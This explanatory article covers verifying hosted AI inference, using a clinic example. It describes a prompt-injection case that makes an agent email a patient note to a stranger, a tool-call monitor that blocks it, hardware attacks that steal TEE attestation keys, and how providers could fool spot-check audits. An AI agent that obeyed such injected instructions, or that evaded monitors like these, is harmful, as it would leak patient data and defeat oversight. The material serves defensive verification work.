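Tool calls lengthen the chain. Suppose the clinic's model looks up each drug in an outside database before it writes the summary. A web page or database entry could contain hidden instructions that cause the model to call a different tool, such as one that emails the note to a stranger. A receipt for the final summary would not show that call.

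Duddu and colleagues record every step. A planning model first turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls, before the agent reads anything from outside. A monitor in the TEE then compares each call with the list, blocks those that differ and adds every event to a hash chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ || i || mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of event i. An event may be a call, a check, a tool's response or a blocked attempt. The attestation report contains the final value and a hash that records how the events branch when several agents work in parallel. If the operator removes a call from the record, the recalculated chain no longer matches the report. The clinic can therefore check every tool call and the model used at each step.

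Each call must match the expected tool, parameters and position, so an agent that picks its second search term from the results of the first would probably be blocked. The researchers tested the design with 333 simulated tools that returned placeholder responses, so its usefulness with real tools is still uncertain.

The tools run outside the TEE. The record can show that the database returned a certain list of interactions and that the model used it. To verify that the database's publisher issued that list, the clinic needs the publisher's signature on the list.

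## How hardware keys are stolen and what limits the damage

The clinic's checks all depend on a signing key staying inside a chip. Someone who copies that key to a laptop can write a report with the measurement 9c41…, set the debug bit to 0, add the clinic's nonce and a hash of their own public key, and sign it. The signature is valid, so the clinic's verifier accepts the report.

The forger can use one chip's key to sign reports describing any machine, real or invented, because verifiers normally accept every genuine chip of an approved type. A dishonest operator could take the key from one server and run the clinic's service on ordinary machines with readable memory. But the forger cannot change the chip's identity, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip. Several of the remedies below depend on this.

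### Why equal ciphertexts leak secrets

A server with a TEE encrypts data on the way from the processor to the memory modules. Intel's and AMD's server chips do this deterministically, which means that the encrypted value c depends only on the key K, the address a and the data p:

c = E(K, a, p)

The same data produces different ciphertexts at different addresses, but the same ciphertext each time a program writes it to the same address. As a toy example, suppose a bit p at one address is encrypted as 7p + 38, so that 0 becomes 38 and 1 becomes 45. Someone who records 38, 45, 38, 38 can tell without the key that the first, third and fourth values are equal. If they also know from the program's public source code that the first value is always 0, they can work out that the whole sequence is 0, 1, 0, 0.

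Signing programs are vulnerable to this kind of comparison. To make a signature with ECDSA, the algorithm behind AMD's and Intel's attestation keys, a program picks a fresh secret number k and uses it in a long multiplication. To save time, it first stores intermediate results in a table, then reads k a few bits at a time and fetches the entry those bits select. An observer who has recorded the ciphertext of each entry can tell which one the program fetches. With 16 entries, each match reveals four bits, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit k.

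Knowing k for one signature is enough to compute the private key d. With h as the hash of the signed message, r and s as the two halves of the signature, and all arithmetic done modulo a fixed public number:

s = (h + r·d) / k, so d = (s·k − h) / r

For example, if the fixed number is 23, h = 10, r = 3, s = 20 and k = 5, then s·k − h is 90. Dividing 90 by 23 leaves a remainder of 21, and dividing 21 by 3 gives the private key, 7. Careful programmers write signing code whose running time does not depend on k, but this does not protect k from someone who compares ciphertexts.

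Chip makers could avoid the problem by mixing in a value that changes with every write. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers did this, according to Sakurai. But the processor then has to store and fetch those values, which uses memory and slows it down. Chip makers dropped the feature from server chips so that they could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, which would have been too little to run the clinic's 140-gigabyte model.

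### TEE.fail

In *Poster: TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe reading these ciphertexts from DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the traffic with an outdated measuring instrument. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which a dishonest operator already has but a burglar would have to gain separately. This control is needed partly because the instrument can record only one memory channel.

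On Intel machines, the team targeted the provisioning certification key, which certifies the quoting enclave's key. SGX and TDX both depend on it, and a small Intel program uses it in encrypted memory. The researchers extracted the key from a machine with the status UpToDate, Intel's highest rating. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements still verified as UpToDate.

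The team took a genuine GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own, together with a forged processor quote, so they did not need to break NVIDIA's keys. A front end for a language model and a hosting tool for programming notebooks both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. Putting a hash of the GPU's report into the processor's report data does not prevent this, because the forger also writes the report data.

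AMD's Zen 5 server processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which blocks software versions of the attack. The ciphertexts still travel over the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues used them to recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's own attestation key. A clinic connected to such a machine would therefore get a true report about a program whose secrets an attacker can read, including the keys it uses for TLS and for receipts. Stealing the TLS key also makes a relay attack possible.

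Better protection for the attestation key alone would not solve the problem. The researchers showed this by also attacking the blockchain platform Secret Network. They read the platform's own key from an SGX enclave and used it to obtain the master key that protects the network's confidential data, without using the attestation key.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks became public about a month before TEE.fail:

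| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the added board does | Passes on encrypted traffic for recording | Redirects memory addresses | Passes on encrypted traffic for recording |
| Cost | Under $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| Targets | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | An SGX signing key and forged SGX reports | Reading and writing protected memory | A key for forging SGX and TDX reports, and program keys on AMD |

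WireTap, by members of the same team, took under 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret seed its members share.

Battering RAM instead uses an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the hardware does not guard. SEV-SNP reports can show that the processor checked for such duplicates at start-up, but Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM creates them later, while the machine is running. A clinic that requires reports to show this check is therefore still exposed.

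Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven says that data-center maintenance staff or a government surveillance program could get the necessary access, and that the attack leaves no trace.

### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

In 2026, Shen and Qin published a way to extract AMD's root seed without physical access to the server. They tested Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors and installed altered firmware through the server's management controller, which administrators can use remotely.

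The first step, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the secure processor. Milan chips check AMD's signature on encrypted firmware but do not check the result after decryption, so an attacker can change the code that runs by changing the decryption key, and the signature stays valid. In response, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware for these chips in 2021 and raised the firmware's security version. But the chip's first boot code cannot be changed and accepts old firmware, so an operator can always go back to a vulnerable version.

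This step alone does little damage to attestation, because a chip running the old firmware derives the signing key for the old version. A clinic that requires a newer version rejects the chip's reports.

The second step, BadFuse, removes that protection. AMD stores the root seed in fuses, tiny elements that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The chip stops later firmware from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. Writing a 1 to a fuse changes the seed, and therefore the chip's signing key, only if the fuse held a 0, so an attacker can recover the seed by writing a 1 to each fuse in turn and checking whether the key changes. AMD had designed checksums that could have exposed the altered seed, but they were inactive on these chips.

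Shen and Qin found a second route. They could make the chip trust their own firmware-signing key and load firmware labeled version 255. Version 255 is the top of AMD's hash chain, and its seed is the root seed.

With the root seed, the attacker can sign as any version, including one that AMD has not released yet, so the clinic's minimum version no longer helps. A firmware update doesn't help either, because the seed is part of the chip.

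The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until May 12. They reported BadFuse in April. AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a known vulnerability. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that vulnerability as mitigated since 2021 and says the attack is impossible on current firmware. This is a weak answer for anyone relying on attestation, because the operator, the party the clinic distrusts, chooses the firmware.

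Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. MilanLaunchy fails on the next two generations because they also check the decrypted firmware, but there might be another way to run code on the secure processor. AMD has a separate root certificate for each product line, so the clinic can protect itself from forged Milan reports by rejecting everything signed under Milan's root.

### The manufacturers' position

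Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It does not plan to assign a vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM, and notes that it had already described these limits in a 2021 publication. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps this position for DDR5, although the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. AMD plans no mitigations either (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Its notice on duplicated addresses, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, gives the same reason.

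The manufacturers published these limits in advance. But many customers use a TEE because they do not trust the machine's operator, who has physical access by default. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in several blockchain networks, which let anyone with a valid report join from any location.

The problem extends beyond blockchains. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI company that processes confidential data on a reputable cloud. The company knows where its machines are, but its customers cannot verify this cryptographically. Flashbots, the research group where several of the paper's authors work, describes health institutes that train a shared model on patient data while different organizations own the hardware, manage the host and operate the virtual machine. The clinic is in a similar position. Its attestation report can rule out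 tampering by an operator who only misuses software, but not by one who also opens the server.

According to the Ritual developer's survey, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to afterwards.

### Testing the remedies

Each remedy moves the clinic's trust somewhere else:

| Remedy | What it assumes | What gets past it |
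|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | The flaw is in replaceable code, and old versions get different keys | An interposer, or a stolen root seed |
| Revocation | Someone discovers the theft | A stolen key that nobody knows about |
| List of approved processors | Every chip on the list is out of attackers' reach | An attack on a listed chip |
| Proof of location | The data center does not attack its own machines | A dishonest data center |
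| Organizational endorsement | The organization guards its machines and keeps its records current | An insider, or tampering before delivery |
| New memory encryption | Operators replace their processors | A flaw elsewhere in the chip |

Firmware updates have repaired serious flaws. On some Zen 5 products, a host administrator could change how the chip routes certain memory traffic and so compromise the integrity of a confidential virtual machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates that fix this. After another flaw, which let an administrator load malicious microcode, AMD made it possible for a virtual machine to confirm the fix through its attestation report, so the clinic doesn't have to take the operator's word for it. But Intel has said that no microcode update can change its memory encryption, so its chips already in service will stay vulnerable to interposers.

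**Revocation.** Intel and AMD both publish lists of revoked certificates. These lists help only once someone knows about a theft, which is hard to discover because forged reports look exactly like genuine ones. One warning sign would be the same chip identity appearing in many places at once. A large verification service is better placed to notice this than a small user such as a clinic.

According to Intel's certificate specification, its provisioning key depends on both the chip and the platform's security version. An update gives the machine a new key, and a verifier that requires the new version rejects reports signed with the old key. But an attacker who still has the machine can extract the new key too. On a Milan chip the seed is permanent, so if it is stolen, the only safe response is to reject that chip permanently.

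Revocation also raises doubts about old receipts. Suppose AMD revokes a chip's certificate in June because someone stole its key in March. A receipt dated February may be genuine, or a forger may have written it in May with a false date. The clinic can tell the difference only if it has independent evidence of the date, such as a February entry in a transparency log.

**Lists of approved processors.** The major server TEEs give each processor an identifier that stays the same across updates. If the clinic accepts only listed identifiers, a key stolen from any other chip is useless, because the manufacturer's certificate identifies the chip it came from. This is the strictest remedy available today and the least convenient. The provider must tell the clinic whenever it replaces a server, and cannot move the service to an unlisted machine during an outage. The clinic also needs someone reliable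 to draw up the list, since an identifier shows which chip signed a report but not where the chip is.

**Proof of Cloud.** Rezabek and colleagues propose a second signature that shows the machine is in a known data center. The cloud company certifies the TPM in each server, or the virtual TPM it provides for each virtual machine. When the virtual machine boots, it records the boot in both Intel's run-time registers and the TPM's registers. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the records. For example, Intel's RTMR1 and the TPM's registers 2 to 5 both cover the kernel and its start-up options. This comparison is meant to stop an operator from combining a TPM report from a real data center with a processor report from a machine on a workbench.

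The researchers built a prototype on Intel TDX in Google's cloud. The method does not yet work on SEV-SNP, which has no run-time registers. The method also assumes that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That is plausible for a large company with many customers, but less convincing for a small hosting firm or a single employee with a key to the server room. Sakurai adds that TPMs have also had security flaws, and that getting their signatures takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds.

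The Proof of Cloud Alliance uses the name "Proof of Cloud" for a registry that links chip identifiers to locations. Members add machines by majority vote. The Ritual developer's survey found that only the basic level, where people visit a site to confirm that the hardware is there, was in operation. The planned public registry could not yet be searched. A visit proves only where a machine was on that day.

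**Organizational endorsement.** TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal, lets any organization vouch for its own machines by signing certificates that contain their chips' identifiers. The clinic's verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report, or in the manufacturer's certificate, with the one in the organization's certificate. A forger with a stolen key fails this comparison unless the key came from one of the organization's chips. The organization can also revoke a certificate as soon as it sells a server or suspects an attack, without waiting for the manufacturer.

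Sakurai's prototype covers Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The design does not address attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, for instance through poor management or supply-chain tampering.

Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The statement uses an identifier that changes when the owner resets the platform to its factory state, so old statements stop working.

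Microsoft and Amazon sign evidence that a confidential machine runs in their cloud, according to the Ritual developer's survey. At the time of the survey, Google published no such signature for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, and the developer says a machine in a basement running Google's published firmware would produce the same kind of report. Amazon's Nitro does not encrypt memory, so its customers rely entirely on Amazon for protection against physical access.

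A reader of the survey objected that this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon again. The author replied that endorsements address one specific danger, an attacker with physical control of the machine, and that compelled access by governments remains unsolved. The objection is strong when the clinic distrusts the organization that signs. If the cloud company endorses its own chips, the clinic knows whom to blame but still can't tell whether anyone has opened the server. An independent inspector who signs the list of chips would give the clinic more assurance but would have to visit regularly.

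A chip's location and ownership offer no protection against the Milan attack. An intruder or a dishonest administrator could extract the root seed remotely, even from a chip in a well-guarded data center, and the forged reports would carry the identity of an endorsed chip.

Intel's newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that adds integrity protection to memory, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks that duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM. The encryption is still deterministic, so this mode would not stop an attacker who only records ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that varies with every write and still works for large memories. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such hardware. Other researchers are working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which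 probing tends to destroy, but that program alone will take four years.

A clinic could also send each note to several operators and compare the summaries. If the settings make the model's output repeatable, one honest operator is enough to expose an altered answer. But every additional operator holds a copy of the note, which makes leaks more likely. For patient records, one machine in a well-guarded building is the better choice.

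### If a signature algorithm breaks

Stealing a key requires attacking a particular chip. But if a mathematician or an AI system broke the signature algorithm, an attacker could compute private keys from public ones without attacking any hardware.

Every link in the chain relies on signatures, so the damage would reach all of them:

| Link | What a forger could do | What the clinic could still use |
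|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU reports | Compute the manufacturer's root key and sign reports for chips that do not exist | Nothing in a new report |
| Firmware | Sign altered firmware and run it on genuine chips | Nothing, if the chip cannot change its algorithm |
| Source code | Forge build records, audit statements and the signed root of a transparency log | A reproducible build, which needs only hashes |
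| Model weights | Sign a different model in the publisher's name | A hash that the clinic computed from the published weights |
| Connection | Pose as the attested machine | Nothing, if TLS uses the same algorithm |
| Receipt | Write a receipt for an answer that no model gave | An older receipt whose hash the clinic or an independent log already held |

A measurement hash of 9c41… would still identify the same program, but nobody could trust a signed statement that a machine was running it.

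If the signature algorithm fails, every certificate that uses it fails at once, and most of the remedies for a stolen key would fail too. A forger with the manufacturer's root key could issue a certificate that ties their own key to any chip on the clinic's list. The forger could also sign a false revocation list, or break an organization's signing key and use it to endorse an invented chip. When a key is stolen but the algorithm is still secure, the clinic can rely on the rest of the certificate chain to limit the damage.

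The key exchange in TLS uses a different kind of algorithm. If that algorithm were broken, someone who had recorded the clinic's encrypted traffic could decrypt old notes years later, and no software update could prevent that. Signatures are easier to replace in time, because a forged signature harms only those who still accept the algorithm when they check it. Old receipts are the exception, so the clinic should get independent timestamps for any it may need in a dispute.

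The attestation keys in use are not post-quantum keys, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Shen and Qin describe AMD's VCEK as an ECDSA key, and Intel's certification service issues certificates for ECDSA attestation. A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute ECDSA private keys. It could also compute the private keys for RSA, which AMD uses to sign the secure processor's firmware.

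NIST has standardized a post-quantum signature algorithm called ML-DSA. It rests on a different mathematical problem from those behind ECDSA and RSA, so a break of either would not necessarily affect it. Its shortest signatures take up 2,420 bytes, while AMD's SEV-SNP report has room for only 512, and adopting it would require changes to the report format, the certificates and the verifiers. The boot code that checks firmware signatures is permanent, so a chip whose code recognizes only RSA would have to be replaced.

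A provider can already add post-quantum algorithms to the parts of the chain that run in ordinary software, such as TLS and receipts. Post-quantum key exchange is worth demanding now, because someone may be recording the clinic's encrypted notes today to decrypt them later. Post-quantum receipts help the clinic less, because the key that signs them gets its authority from the processor's report, which is signed with ECDSA. A forger who can break ECDSA can write a report for their own key and use that key to sign false receipts.

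## Checking inference without trusting the hardware

If a forger uses a stolen hardware key to hide the use of a smaller model, the clinic can still check the summary it receives. It has the patient's note, and the claimed model's publisher has released the weights, so someone the clinic trusts can run that model on the note using other hardware.

### Running the model again

The verifier needs the same weights, prompt, settings and random seed as the provider. In their work on preventing weight theft through a server's answers, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that inference is nearly deterministic once the verifier knows the seed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives the seed from a client-supplied nonce so that the provider can't pick a convenient one.

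Inference is only nearly deterministic because GPUs round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a GPU keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 and four terms of 0.004. If it starts from 1.00, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the small terms first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02. If this total is the model's score for the word "warfarin" and "aspirin" scores 1.01, the order of addition determines which drug appears in the summary. Every later word can then change too, because each word the model generates becomes part of its input.

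Different types of GPU split long sums in different ways. Even a single GPU may add the terms in a different order depending on how many requests it processes at once. Deterministic kernels prevent this by fixing the order, but they are usually slower. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the slowdown by using them selectively. It found that batching rarely changes a token, and only does so when the top two candidates have almost equal scores. Rechecking only the steps with such near-ties, 18.56 percent of the total, restored deterministic output on Llama-3.1-8B. The method assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so it may need different rules for random sampling.

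A checker can also accept small differences. It feeds the model the note and the provider's summary, then compares the score of each token in the summary with the highest score at that position. This is much faster than generating a new summary, because the GPU can process all the positions together. If the provider's token scores slightly below the top token, rounding is the likely cause. Repeated large gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

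### Fingerprints and token tests

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, has the provider record a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. The fingerprint is a polynomial that encodes only the largest activations. For example, if the two largest are 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5, the line 2x + 3 passes through both, so the provider sends only 2 and 3. The checker then runs the claimed model over the same text. If the provider used that model, the checker finds the largest activations at positions 2 and 5, with values close to 7 and 13. If the provider used a different model, the checker might find a 9 at position 1, where the line gives 5.

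For an 8-billion-parameter model, the final activations for 32 tokens take up 262 kilobytes, while TOPLOC's fingerprint of them takes up 258 bytes. The fingerprints for a 320-token summary would take up about 2.6 kilobytes. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, including across different types of GPU.

But a matching fingerprint does not prove that the large model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the summary and then run the large model over it once to get genuine activations, which costs much less than writing it with the large model.

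Token tests address this by checking the provider's choice of tokens. The test in *DiFR* compares each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would choose with the same seed. The provider does no extra work, because the test uses the output text as evidence. Within 300 output tokens, the test detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, and a variant that also uses compressed activations needed only two tokens. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the checker sets the threshold.

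Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers for a harder task, since 8-bit copies differ less from the original than 4-bit ones, but the classifiers also lacked the seed and the reference model. Both fingerprints and token tests require the checker to have the weights. If the weights are secret, the provider has to choose someone to trust with them, and the clinic depends on that choice.

### How many answers to recheck

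The clinic does not have to recheck every summary. Suppose a provider falsifies 1 percent of its answers and the clinic rechecks 300 chosen at random. Each has a 99 percent chance of being honest, so the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

| Share of answers falsified | Random rechecks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

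A clinic that sends 400 notes a day and rechecks 10 of them needs 30 days to complete 300 rechecks. If 1 percent of the summaries are false, the provider has sent 120 false ones by then. Each has a 2.5 percent chance of being rechecked, so on average the clinic catches its first after about 40. Spot checks can therefore deter a provider from routinely using a smaller model to save money, but they do little to protect an individual patient, whose false summary would go unchecked 97.5 percent of the time.

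The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only 80 percent of false answers, the chance of catching at least one in 300 checks falls to 91 percent. False alarms matter even more. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers has a 95 percent chance of flagging an honest provider at least once in 300 checks. Reducing that chance to about 3 percent requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

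A provider that can recognize the tests can defeat them. If an auditor sends invented notes from a separate account, the provider can use the right model for that account and a smaller one for everyone else. The clinic should instead draw its sample from real requests, and only after the provider has signed a receipt for each answer. The provider must not be able to predict the draw, or to alter or withdraw a receipt afterwards. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which having the provider compute on text it cannot read lets the client verify the inference with only a few extra tokens.

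### Dispute games

When a recheck fails, the provider may claim that the checker made the mistake. A dispute game lets a referee settle the disagreement without running the whole model. *opML* (2024) describes a game in which both parties run the same program, record its state after each step, and repeatedly halve the range of steps in dispute.

Suppose the program has eight steps, and the parties agree on the starting state but not on the final one. They compare their states after step 4 and find them equal, so the error came later. Their states differ after step 6 but are equal after step 5, so the error is in step 6. The referee runs only step 6, starting from the state after step 5, which both parties accept. A program with eight steps needs three comparisons, and one with a million needs about 20.

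In opML, the referee is a program on a blockchain. *Verde* (2025) applies the idea to machine-learning programs, where the parties dispute a single mathematical operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If they disagree about the weights or data that went into the operation, a Merkle proof can settle the dispute. The referee has to recompute the operation only when they disagree about its result.

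Dispute games require exact reproducibility, because otherwise a rounding difference could make an honest party lose. They also require at least one honest party who checks the answer and objects if it is wrong. The answer is provisional until the objection period ends, but the clinician reads the summary immediately, so the game is better at deciding who should pay for an error than at preventing harm from it.

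### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, nobody has to run the model again, and the clinic needs neither the weights nor a GPU. The provider proves that a model with committed weights produced this output from this input:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree.
2. Developers rewrite the model in whole-number arithmetic and express it as constraints, equations that hold only if every step is correct.
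3. For each request, the provider runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to them.
4. The provider answers random challenges about these values. A hash of the earlier messages generates the challenges, so the client does not have to be online.
5. The client checks the answers against the commitments.

If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the weights hidden.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that most of the model's computation consists of sums of products, which the sumcheck protocol can verify without adding up all the terms. Suppose four products are 3, 5, 2 and 4, and the prover claims that they sum to 14. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y gives these products, in order, as f(0,0), f(0,1), f(1,0) and f(1,1).

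1. The prover sends g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 8 − 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 2. The prover sends h(y) = f(3, y) = 2y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 0 + 2 = 2.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, calculates h(5) = 10, and uses the commitment to check that f(3, 5) is 10.

A prover who claims the sum is 15 has to send a different line in step 1, such as 8 − x. Two different lines share at most one point, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. The prover then has to defend this value in the next round and eventually fails the check against the commitment. A sum of a million products takes only about 20 rounds.

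Real proofs do this arithmetic modulo a prime, so a prover could substitute one number for another with the same remainder. Modulo 23, for example, 25 and 2 are the same. Solberg's system therefore also proves that every quantity stays within limits that prevent it from wrapping around the system's prime, which is about 2.1 billion. For functions that are not sums of products, such as exponentials, provers use lookup arguments, which show that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

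Proof systems use whole numbers because ordinary floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) finds that simulating floating-point arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

Early systems could handle only small models at a reasonable speed. For GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware. Qu, Sun and colleagues reduced it to under 25 seconds in *zkGPT*. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, zkPyTorch took 150 seconds per token, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

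In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to prove inference for a 13-billion-parameter model. In December 2025, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) still considered proofs infeasible for interactive use of a model such as Llama-3-70B and described expansion factors of 1,000 to 10,000. Two systems published in November 2026 have far lower overheads. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the first, FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it takes 70 to 95 times as long as ordinary inference. The second, Solberg's Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long on its main test model.

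| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | One H100 GPU | 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |
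| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because its GPU is faster. At Sable's rate for 4,096 tokens, the clinic's model would take:

70 billion parameters × 4,096 tokens × 0.69 trillionths of a second ≈ 198 seconds

This is an extrapolation, since Solberg did not test a model of that size. If it holds, proofs for 400 such requests a day would keep one GPU busy for 22 hours. At the price Solberg uses, $2.50 per GPU-hour, each proof would cost about 14 cents.

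FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs take up only about 18.8 megabytes per request. But by default a proof covers only one token, and the system does not check random sampling. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply to a looser standard, but it still accepts a reply that someone has cut short. For the clinic, the missing end could contain a drug interaction. Sable proves the whole answer, including the sampling and the decision to stop. Its proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, though this doesn't matter for a published model.

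The provider also has to serve the whole-number version of the model, which is slightly less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the standard 16-bit model at 86.3 percent of positions. It scored 81.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2 percent for the standard model. But rechecking is exact, because whole-number sums come out the same in any order.

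### Proving only part of a run

A provider can save time by proving only some of the work. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the model separately and uses a chain of hashes to connect each layer's output to the next layer's input. This needs much less memory than one proof for the whole model. Published speeds for such systems need careful reading, though. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that NanoZK's figure of 68 seconds per block for a GPT-2-sized model is a projection, and that full security still requires a proof of every layer.

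With the sampling approach in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the whole run and then proves a random selection of layers. If the provider altered one of 80 layers and proves eight, the clinic has a 10 percent chance of catching it. If the provider used a different model, every layer is wrong, so a single proof is enough. The provider must not be able to predict or influence the selection. If the selection depends only on the provider's commitment, a dishonest provider can vary the commitment until the selection misses the altered layer. The largest test, on Llama-2-70B, was a single run.

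*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the activations but reveals only those on sampled paths through the model, instead of producing a full proof. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388.3 seconds for its proof. But the method's security depends on different models leaving clearly different activations, which experiments can support but not prove. The method is better suited to repeated audits than to checking a single decision, such as one about a patient.

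### How these methods compare with a TEE

| Method | What it shows about a summary | Who can read the note | Extra computing | Whom or what the clinic trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with a receipt | Approved code signed it | The approved program, and anyone who breaks the TEE | A few percent | The chip maker and whoever guards the server |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced it | The provider | 41 to 95 times the inference, in the two systems above | Cryptography and the verifying software |
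| Full recheck | It fits the reference model within a tolerance | The provider and the checker | Up to one more run | The checker |
| Spot checks | Nothing about most summaries, but frequent cheating would probably show | The provider, and the checker for sampled notes | 2.5% for 10 full reruns in 400 | The checker and a fair draw |
| Dispute game | Nobody has successfully challenged it | The provider and the challengers | One more run per challenger | At least one honest challenger |

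A TEE is the only one of these methods that hides the note from the machine's operator. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the provider's weights from the clinic, but the provider still reads the note to produce the answer and the proof. Splitting the computation between two servers can also hide the note, but this fails if their operators collude.

A proof gives the clinic stronger evidence of integrity than a TEE does. It covers the computation itself, so an intruder who alters the output or the weights while the model is running cannot produce a valid proof for the result, even with physical access to the server. FlashProve and Sable use hashes and error-correcting codes instead of elliptic curves, so their proofs would remain secure if ECDSA were broken, while every new attestation report would become worthless. The provider's commitment would still have to reach the clinic by a route that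 a forger could not alter.

### Limiting the harm from a stolen key

The clinic can keep the TEE for confidentiality and add random rechecks in case someone has stolen the chip's key:

1. The attested machine returns a receipt with each summary, and the settings it covers include the seed.
2. At the end of the day, the clinic draws 10 of its 400 receipts at random.
3. A separate machine runs a token test on these summaries, using the published weights.
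4. If a summary fails, the clinic has a third machine repeat the test. If it fails again, the clinic stops accepting reports from that chip and treats its earlier receipts as suspect.

The second machine must not depend on the same key. One the clinic owns is best because the notes stay in the building. It can be slow, since it has all night for 10 summaries. If the clinic has to rent a machine, it should choose a TEE from another manufacturer.

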